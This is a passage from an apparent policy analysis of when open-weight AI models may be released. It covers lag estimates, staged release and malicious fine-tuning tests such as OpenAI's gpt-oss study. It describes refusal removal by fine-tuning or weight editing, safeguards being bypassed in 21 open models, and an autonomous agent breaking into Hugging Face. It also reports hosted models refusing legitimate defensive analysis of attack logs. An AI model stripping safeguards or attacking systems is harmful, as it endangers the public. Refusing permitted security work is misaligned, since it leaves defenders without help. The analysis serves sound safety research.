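The argument from substitutes is weakest for opportunistic attackers. Their λ is close to zero, so withholding a model denies them almost all the value they would get from its publication. A developer may be right that determined attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service, will get the ability anyway, but a much larger number of amateurs may not.

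An incident from July 2026 shows how open-weight models can help defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company's response team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work or how long it takes to get an exception.

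### When withholding helps

To rank policies, Commey adds up benefits and harms over time:

W = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> e<sup>−ρt</sup> (b − H) dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits from a policy, such as privacy, competition and local control. H is expected harm, which grows with the adversaries' lead over the defenders and with the amount of opportunistic misuse. The discount rate ρ makes later effects count for less, and I is a one-off loss, which for open weights reflects that nobody can recall them.

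In a simplified version where harm rises in a straight line, there can be a tipping point. Publication beats control once adversaries find substitutes faster than

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

θ is the advantage control would have over publication if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total discounted harm they would do if they had the model from the first day. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and a θ of 0.5, the tipping point is a rate of 0.35 substitutes per year, or an average wait of 2.9 years. If adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that on average, publication is better. With a θ of 0.8, the tipping point falls to an average wait of under nine months, so control remains better unless a substitute is expected within that time.

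There may be no tipping point. If opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is large enough, θ reaches 1 and control is the better choice however quickly adversaries find substitutes. If the benefits of openness are large enough, publication is the better choice even when adversaries find substitutes slowly.

A reference rule usually applies when the substitute already exists. Suppose a hostile state holds an equivalent model and will keep it under either policy. Publication with default safeguards is then better than control if the yearly gain in benefits, plus the harm that newly equipped defenders prevent, minus the extra opportunistic misuse, exceeds ρ times the extra one-off loss. The hostile state's existing access therefore removes one objection to publication, but a reviewer still has to consider misuse by amateurs and the irreversibility of release.

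Commey also considers giving selected defenders the model first and publishing later. This creates a head start only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. With a deployment rate μ, an adversary rate λ<sub>S</sub> and a window of τ years, the chance of that is

μ / (μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>)

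If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (λ<sub>S</sub> = 4), a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would do little better.

The fuller version of the model compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with default safeguards are best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Permanent control is best more often when misuse by amateurs is severe, in 38.2% of cases in the highest quarter of the misuse range and 2.5% in the lowest. The adversaries' speed matters less, with control best in 25.3% of cases where they are slowest and 12.9% where they are fastest.

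Commey chose the ranges to illustrate competing effects, so these shares are not the odds that publication is right. Widening the ranges raises control's share to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights. Nobody has measured the main inputs, including how long adversaries need to find a substitute and how many attackers would act only if the weights were public. The model can't produce an open-release threshold, but it provides a list of things a developer should have to estimate before claiming that a release adds little.

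The choice of reference model also matters. An open-weight model that is cheap to run is a substitute for nearly everyone, including amateurs, which gives DeepSeek's L1 a solid basis. A closed model is a much poorer substitute for amateurs, because its host can refuse their requests and close their accounts. A developer who compares a candidate with a hosted model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and o3, must therefore also argue that the hosted model would be safe enough without those controls. Comparing the candidate with an open-weight model makes a stronger case, but it lowers the estimated benefits of release as well as the risks, because defenders can already download an equivalent model too.

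### The ratchet objection

A reference rule can look cautious at every release and still let the ceiling rise without limit. Suppose a developer may publish a model up to 3% more dangerous than the most dangerous public one. The new model becomes the reference for the next decision, so after n releases that use the full allowance, the ceiling has grown by a factor of 1.03<sup>n</sup>. It rises by 34% after ten releases and doubles after twenty-four, without anyone having decided that a model twice as dangerous is acceptable.

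Few rules state how much additional risk they allow, so in practice the limits of the tests are likely to determine it. Developers usually ask whether a model is "comparable" to others, and tests can't detect small differences. Suppose the reference model solves half of 200 dangerous tasks. A model that is 3% better would solve 51.5% on average, but the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need roughly 17,000 tasks. A rule against measurable increases in risk therefore allows many increases that are too small for the tests to detect.

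How far the objection applies depends on the rule's wording. DeepSeek's L1 covers only models below the strongest open-weight model, so L1 releases can't raise the ceiling, barring testing errors. The objection applies much more strongly to L2. If the strongest open-weight model scores 100 in some risk area and the closed frontier scores 130, one L2 release could raise the open reference to just under 130, as much as nine steps of 3% would. The frontier also rises, and the L2 range rises with it. By Thinking Machines' account, Inkling was no stronger than models already public, so its release didn't raise the ceiling in those fields.

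Supporters of reference rules can say that each step was harmless, since the tenth release added only 3% given what was already public. This is true, but what was public depended on nine earlier releases that the same rule had approved. Their better argument is that society's defences may improve in the meantime, so a 34% rise might be tolerable over ten years but not over ten months. The rule does not distinguish these cases, because it counts releases without measuring how well defenders are keeping up.

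### Stopping the ratchet

The most direct fix is a fixed red line, so that a model may be published only if it adds little to the reference and also stays below an absolute limit. If the reference starts at 100 and the line is at 120, six steps of 3% raise the ceiling to about 119, and the line blocks the seventh. DeepSeek's policy includes such a limit in its red-line analysis but requires a documented margin only for L3, so an L2 model could apparently pass just below the limit.

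A fixed red line has the problem that reference rules were meant to solve, because once another developer publishes a model beyond the line, withholding a similar one may prevent little harm. But if the line moved each time this happened, it would become another reference rule. It seems better to use the comparison with available models to decide how much testing a model needs, as Tse and colleagues do, and to use the red line to decide whether the model can be released. Developers would sometimes withhold a model even when that prevented little harm, but the limit would stay fixed.

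Cumulative review is a less strict fix. Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether the trend across releases has changed the appropriate threshold, and DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. Neither specifies how much accumulated risk should stop a release. One option would be to fix a baseline, such as the strongest open-weight model on a given date, and require a full review once risk has risen more than 10% above it. Three increases of 3% would stay within that limit, and a fourth would trigger the review.

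For this to work, testers would have to keep running the same tests on the old baseline, and someone would have to count releases across the whole industry. If ten developers each publish one model that is 3% more dangerous than the last, the ceiling rises by the same 34% as if one developer had published all ten. No company reviewing only its own releases would find an increase of more than 3%.

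## How long should open weights trail the closed frontier?

Defenders need time, but a rule that counts releases doesn't measure the time between them. Some proposals therefore set the margin in months, so that developers publish weights at a given level of ability only some months after closed models reach it.

Open-weight models already trail closed ones without a rule requiring it, so a rule changes something only if it lengthens that lag. "A few months" may mean the existing lag, a fixed delay that a rule imposes, or a staged release in which the developer widens access as evidence comes in, and each of these is counted from a different date.

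| | The count starts when | The count ends when | What sets the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing lag | A closed model reaches a level of ability | An open-weight model reaches it | Competition, money and skill |
| Fixed delay | The closed model comes out, or on another date the rule names | The required months have passed | The rule |
| Staged release | The developer lets in its first outside users | The evidence supports publishing the weights, if it ever does | The developer's reading of the evidence |

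A fixed delay can also run from a company's own hosted release. In 2025, xAI said it would open older Grok models after about six months. If every company waited six months between hosting a model and publishing its weights, a company whose hosted model was level with the frontier would publish six months behind it, while a company whose hosted model was five months behind would publish eleven months behind, even though its model was less dangerous.

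### How far behind open-weight models are now

Several groups have measured the existing lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published estimates for general ability in October 2025 and May 2026. Its newsletter covered a third estimate, for cyber ability, in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counted the lag in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

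| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter count |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Roughly 2 to 6 months on release day |

The figures disagree less than they seem to, because the sources count differently.

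Raschka's method is the simplest. When a model's weights are released, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released. The leading open-weight model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December.

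The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, and it grows until the next release. If a new open-weight model comes out every four months and each starts two months behind, the lag climbs from two months to six, drops back to two with the next release, and averages four.

Epoch AI's estimate from May 2026 is an average of this kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because the scores are uncertain, it re-estimated them many times from resampled benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as matching a closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

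That test favors open-weight models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

For the earlier estimate, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to catch up at each level of the index between January 2023 and October 2025. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later estimate of four months is well inside that interval, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two, so they are not good evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. The lag also varied widely by model. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a time.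 Raschka's index puts the same Llama model 71 days behind, so the choice of index alone can change the measured lag by more than two months.

AISI tested hacking directly, using 70 short tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On the longer attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the longer attack it did worse than a model from seven months earlier that had not even been at the frontier.

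The long exercises suggest that open-weight models lag further behind on sustained attacks. AISI treats these exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The networks also have no defenders. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it found. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) broadly agreed, finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

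Epoch AI's cyber estimate of six to seven months looks longer than AISI's mostly because it counts back from mid-October, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3 was released. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber version of the index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). Counted from GLM-5.3's release in late August, the lag would be roughly four to six months, close to AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

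Lags also differ by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A rule that took its dates from a general index could be wrong by several months for the skills that pose the danger. For comparisons over long periods, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to measure all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks.

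### Closed models that nobody outside has seen

A company may finish a model well before releasing it, or may never release it. Epoch AI and Raschka both note that their counts leave out such models, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The lag appears to be four months when counted from the release, but the true lag is seven months.

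Epoch AI gives a second reason the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests.

A longer true lag doesn't necessarily give defenders more time. In the example, a bank gains nothing from the months between January and April unless the company gives it early access to the model or warns it about what is coming. If a delay is meant to give defenders time to prepare, it should be measured from when they first get access or a specific warning.

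The choice of start date can shift a deadline by weeks even when everyone agrees on the number of months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Both score higher on Epoch AI's cyber index than GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI published in late August. A six-month rule would have delayed that release until 7 October if it counted from the Mythos announcement, or until 23 October if it counted only publicly available models.

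A rule has to specify which closed models count, because a developer in a hurry would want to count from the earliest date it could find, perhaps that of a rumoured internal model whose abilities nobody outside could check. It also has to cover an open-weight developer that gets ahead of every known closed model, since the waiting period would otherwise never begin. One fix is to count from the day that developer first gives outside defenders access to its own model.

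### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner made the best-known case for using the lag. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to prevent any spread of AI that terrorists could use for catastrophic attacks.

Toner distinguishes between the frontier and a fixed level of ability. Training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it drops quickly. Helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so each year more people can build or run a model that has it. Toner estimates that a model that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be matched on a high-end gaming chip only a couple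 of years later. In August 2025, Epoch AI put that lag at a year or less. Trying to restrict access to a given ability indefinitely would require more and more invasive controls and would still fail.

Toner suggests treating the time before a dangerous ability spreads as an adaptation buffer, which begins when people can clearly foresee the ability and ends when it is widely available. The buffer can be longer than the lag between closed and open models, since it can begin before any model has the ability. Toner thought the buffer had already begun, when she wrote, for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

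Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, or researchers can lengthen it by predicting abilities earlier, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Three months of extra warning should help defenders about as much as three months of extra delay, provided they act on the warning, and it doesn't require delaying any model's release.

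Toner values the existing pattern, in which open equivalents follow private models after months or years, but she doesn't say how long the buffer should be. She reports that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when she presses them, to want something milder, such as delaying the open release of new abilities by a year or two. Like most numbers in this debate, "a year or two" isn't backed by a calculation.

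One number won't fit every danger, because the preparations Toner suggests making during the delay would take different amounts of time. For cybersecurity, she mentions training the operators of critical infrastructure and building defensive tools with the best models available; for biology, screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as a sketch and doesn't claim expertise in either field. Some of the cyber work could be done in months, while a universal flu vaccine could easily take longer than any delay anyone has proposed.

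Toner also acknowledges that the approach could fail. Progress might be so fast that several new threats arrive together, or the defences might prove too hard to build. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, so the buffer would have run out before anyone knew it had begun. The argument also covers only people who misuse AI. Toner is much less confident that societies could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

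### A twelve-month rule in practice

Suppose a closed model reaches some level of hacking ability on 1 January 2027, and open-weight developers are four months behind. Without a rule, one of them would publish a model at that level around 1 May. A rule that requires twelve months makes them wait until 1 January 2028, so it adds eight months. For a required delay D and an existing lag L, the rule adds

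max(0, D − L)

With the same four-month lag, a six-month rule adds two months of delay and a three-month rule adds none. If the lag is six months, as it is by Epoch AI's stricter count, the twelve-month rule adds six months.

The formula also shows that a fixed delay insures against a shrinking lag. If open-weight developers caught up completely, the twelve-month rule would add the full twelve months. AISI has found that the lag on cyber ability has been shrinking since 2025.

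Developers would keep training while they waited. By 1 January 2028, a developer that was still four months behind would have a model level with the closed frontier of 1 September 2027, but it could publish only one level with the frontier of 1 January 2027. It would need to protect eight months' worth of better models from theft. It would probably also want to earn money by hosting them, and would then start to resemble a closed developer that releases its old models.

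The rule also has to bind everyone. If one developer publishes in May, attackers have the ability from then on, and the developers who keep waiting are still held back by the rule, for much less benefit. The extra eight months help most if few attackers can find a substitute in that time, as in Commey's model of withholding. The longer the delay, the more developers can break the rule, because matching the original model keeps getting cheaper.

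Larch is six months behind the best closed models, so its developer could publish it today under a six-month rule but would have to wait another six months under a twelve-month rule. Under either rule, the release date doesn't depend on what Larch can do or whether anyone has used the time to prepare for it.

### What the extra months buy

The best evidence on the value of a head start comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could build complete attacks by itself, and the company gave selected defenders first access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 made a similar ability available to everyone less than five months after Anthropic announced the programme. Mozilla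 used Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla expects the benefit to last, because attackers gain less from flaws that take a skilled person months to find once defenders can find them cheaply by machine.

After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, publish it and get it onto people's computers, and once the fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks in under two days, whereas Firefox and Chrome send out updates weekly. The same approach failed against Chrome, but Ament and colleagues caution that a better model or better prompts might succeed.

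This race starts again with every new fix, and delaying the release of the weights by a few months does not change how long each race lasts afterward. But a delay can let defenders clear much of the backlog of old flaws before most attackers have the model. The remedy for the continuing race is faster patching. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them through testing faster.

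Some defenders take far longer than a week. Suppose the owners of one kind of system take a week on average to install a fix, the owners of another take a year, and each owner's chance of installing it is the same every day until they do. Four months after the fix comes out, virtually all the fast owners have it, but only 28% of the slow ones do (1 − e<sup>−4/12</sup>). After twelve months, 63% of the slow owners have it. Extending the delay from four months to twelve therefore helps many of the slow owners but almost none of the fast ones.

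Hospitals probably belong in the slow group. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the AI safety organisation SaferAI argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The length of a useful delay depends on who has to prepare and how long the work takes. A few months may be plenty for browsers, but a year would still leave many hospitals and power companies exposed. There is no comparable record for biology, where the defences that would matter for a model like Larch include physical stockpiles and vaccines as well as software.

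### Should open models have to stay behind?

One objection is that the danger doesn't justify the wait. In the autumn of 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. Lambert thought attacks would have increased, but that this would have sped up an existing trend. As evidence, Lambert noted that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered to be in the same class as Mythos.

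A surge of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October, which some people began to call "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment. Lambert still thinks harm requires more than a capable model. For example, someone who finds a browser flaw must also get people to visit a malicious website.

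GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what an open Mythos would have done in April, though, because by late August defenders had already had more than four months with Mythos itself. If little happened in September, that head start may be why. Nobody can show this without a 2026 that lacked Glasswing to compare with, but a quiet September supports keeping a lag at least as well as it supports dropping it.

Another objection is that defenders need strong open models as much as attackers do. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose team used GLM-5.2 to investigate a July break-in at the company, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. Judging by the patching figures, both seem partly right. An organisation with its own security team can use a new open model within days, but one that waits for a supplier's update gets little from the model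 and is exposed to attack by anyone else who has it.

A developer can also answer Delangue by giving defenders hosted access early, as Anthropic did. This works for the organisations on the list, but it does less for small companies and for defenders who can't send sensitive records to someone else's computers. A long delay in releasing the weights makes that problem worse.

Long delays could also concentrate power. Thinking Machines worries in particular that the expertise to train AI could end up in a few laboratories. If open models already trail by four months, a four-month rule would not worsen this problem, but a twelve-month rule would worsen it somewhat and a permanent ban would worsen it a great deal. This seems a good reason to require anyone who wants a long delay to say what defensive work requires it.

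A longer lag is also harder to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where control took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That control worked only partly, and it relied on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), warned that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and urged governments to work on reducing harm from the AI that does spread.

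These drawbacks weigh much more against indefinite control than against the pause Toner supports, which would last a few months and apply to the handful of developers near the frontier. Even a short pause would need somebody to check it, though. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but according to The Next Web, it reportedly doesn't cover open models so far.

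### Letting evidence set the date

With staged release, a developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long to withhold the weights. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without publishing the weights, which were still unavailable four days later, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released them only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. OpenAI and Anthropic limit access to their models that are best at hacking to registered organisations, with no end date for the restriction.

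Two weeks is enough to run tests and perhaps fix a few urgent flaws. It covers about two browser updates, whereas Glasswing's members had months. It is also unclear which findings by the partners, if any, would have stopped the release. If none would have, the two weeks were a very short fixed delay.

Thinking Machines proposes a longer sequence of stages. Defenders get hosted access first so they can find and repair weaknesses, much as a software company gets private notice of a flaw before the public does. Vetted defenders then get to fine-tune the model through an API and build tools with it. The winning team in a US government contest for automated cyber defence, for example, fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws. Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's internals to learn how its safeguards fail. Finally, the public gets monitored access, which shows how people try to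 misuse the model while the company can still intervene.

Fine-tuning through an API is the most interesting of these stages for setting a margin. It gives users most of what they want from open weights and lets them do more damage than an ordinary API, but the company keeps the controls that come with hosting the model. If serious misuse appears at this stage, there is good reason to expect worse once people can download the weights.

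Thinking Machines doesn't treat publication as the automatic last step. It also recognises that slow stages would defeat the purpose, because what defenders learn from a model goes out of date as newer ones appear. But the company has yet to decide what evidence each step requires, what should halt the process, and how to measure whether society is ready. Until someone settles these questions, outsiders can't tell whether a company moved on because the evidence was good or because a competitor had released something better. A fixed date is a crude rule, but anyone can check whether a company kept to it.

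A rule could combine both approaches by setting a minimum delay of, say, six months from the day outside defenders first get access to a model at that level, and then requiring evidence that specific defences are in place. For a model that is good at hacking, the evidence might be that the owners of the most exposed systems have installed the fixes that early testers produced. If the defences weren't ready, the developer would have to wait, and an outside reviewer would check again every three months to keep a temporary delay from becoming permanent unnoticed. For Larch, the evidence would matter more than the six months, and it would have to cover defences such as the screening of DNA orders.

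## How does testing a maliciously fine-tuned model set the margin?

During a staged release, outsiders mostly use the model as its developer built it, but people who have the weights can modify it. Some developers therefore use malicious fine-tuning before publishing the weights, which means training a copy of the model to be as dangerous as they can make it. They then judge the model by what that copy can do.

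The threshold stays where it is. Suppose a policy draws its line at 80 on some test of dangerous ability, and a smaller sibling of Larch scores 50 as released. If malicious fine-tuning raises the score to 70, the developer may publish the weights, because even the worst version it could make is under the line. If fine-tuning raises the score to 85, the developer may not, although the version most people would download still scores 50. When a model scores s as released and fine-tuning adds g, the rule is

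s + g < T

where T is the line. This is the same as s < T − g, so g is the margin. Nobody has to pick a number for it in advance, because testers measure it for each model and each kind of danger.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by removing refusals, which makes its existing abilities usable, or by teaching it new ones. If a developer already tests its hosted models using versions that don't refuse, only the new abilities justify setting the open-release threshold below the hosted one.

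If the line were OpenAI's High threshold, Larch would fail immediately because it has already reached that threshold. For models below the line, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats analysis of harm under malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment of open weights, and Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step.

### What refusals hide

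In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much danger refusals conceal. They tested versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with half a billion to 72 billion. They removed the refusals either by fine-tuning the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing the weights directly, without training.

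Dombrowski and colleagues then tested each model in two ways. They measured its knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, which are harmless in themselves, so a model with its refusals intact will usually answer them. They used a separate set of 1,111 harmful requests to measure how often the model complied. They multiplied accuracy by compliance rate to get a rough score for effective dangerous capability, which is high only if both rates are high.

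The share of biology questions that Llama 3 models answered correctly rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with harmful requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. If those two compliance rates held at every size, multiplying accuracy by the difference in compliance would give a gap between the modified and released models of about 0.50 for the smallest (0.55 × 0.90) and about 0.77 for the largest (0.85 × 0.90).

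With refusals on, the combined score was roughly the same across model sizes. A developer who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the model with 405 billion weights was about as safe to publish as the one with 1 billion. A margin measured on a small model can also be too small for a larger model from the same family.

The numbers are better evidence that the gap grows than of how large it is. Random guessing would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so a stripped model that knew nothing could still score about 0.24. The questions also test background knowledge rather than the ability to do the dangerous work. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, and neither had safeguards that resist tampering. Better safeguards might narrow the gap, but existing ones don't seem to withstand attacks. The University of Waterloo's *Major security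 weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and FAR.AI could get past the protections of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

Stripping a model by fine-tuning usually made its answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. Stripping it by direct editing hardly affected those answers. A tester who uses only a crude method may therefore underestimate how capable a careful attacker's model would be.

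### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it removed the model's refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It left out AI self-improvement, the third field in its framework, because the model was not close to the High capability level there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

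The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a good score. Rewarding answers to harmful requests brought refusals close to zero without making the model worse on general benchmarks. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, using a browser and a command line.

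Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both fields. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
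| Practical knowledge that rarely appears in print (biology) | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Explaining why a laboratory procedure failed | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser |
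| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The released model scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It still scored below the experts' 54% on finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and giving the model a browser.

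In cybersecurity, where the original model never refused, fine-tuning hardly helped. The gain on the professional-level puzzles was within the uncertainty of the scores. Other methods, such as letting the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues traced most of the model's failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and hacking practice did not fix these weaknesses.

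The same model therefore had a large g on one biology test and a g close to zero in hacking, and a fixed buffer would have been wrong for at least one of the two.

### From "below o3" to release

OpenAI's argument for publishing was roughly that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High because it was on the whole no better than o3, which was below High. OpenAI also argued that people could already download models with similar abilities. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and these results contributed to the decision to release it.

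The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The other models would probably have scored higher if they had been maliciously fine-tuned too.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. METR, which reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. So a model slightly weaker than o3 might be only slightly below High. Some of the scores also have confidence intervals several points wide.

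Both gpt-oss and o3 are now far behind the frontier. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology when it published gpt-oss, and it now rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Developers near today's frontier can't easily reuse the shortcut of comparing their model with o3, because OpenAI's strongest models are no longer below High. They would have to show directly that their fine-tuned model stays below High, which is harder than showing that it performs worse than another model.

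Few developers have repeated the test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. In the clearest later case, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling but apparently left out the further training in dangerous skills that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

### METR's review

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account. OpenAI showed it an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the evaluations. The early results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, so METR initially judged the method on a stand-in for gpt-oss. METR and other outside reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

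OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because whether a model counted as High might depend on its score on that test. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. It also added training data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely, described the kind of attacker it had in mind, and separated refusals from failures of ability. For one evaluation, it plotted how results changed when the model used more computing power to answer.

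OpenAI reports that it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table lists eight as implemented, including five of the six urgent ones. METR considers the sixth, which was for clear criteria for rating a model High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry that it registers before testing. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registers them.

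This is a serious gap for a method that compares s + g with T. Outsiders can see roughly how capable the fine-tuned gpt-oss was, but they don't know where the threshold is, so they can't tell whether the model passed comfortably or barely.

### Whose attack is it?

The size of g depends on who does the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That seems a sensible limit, since anyone who could would gain little from the release of gpt-oss.

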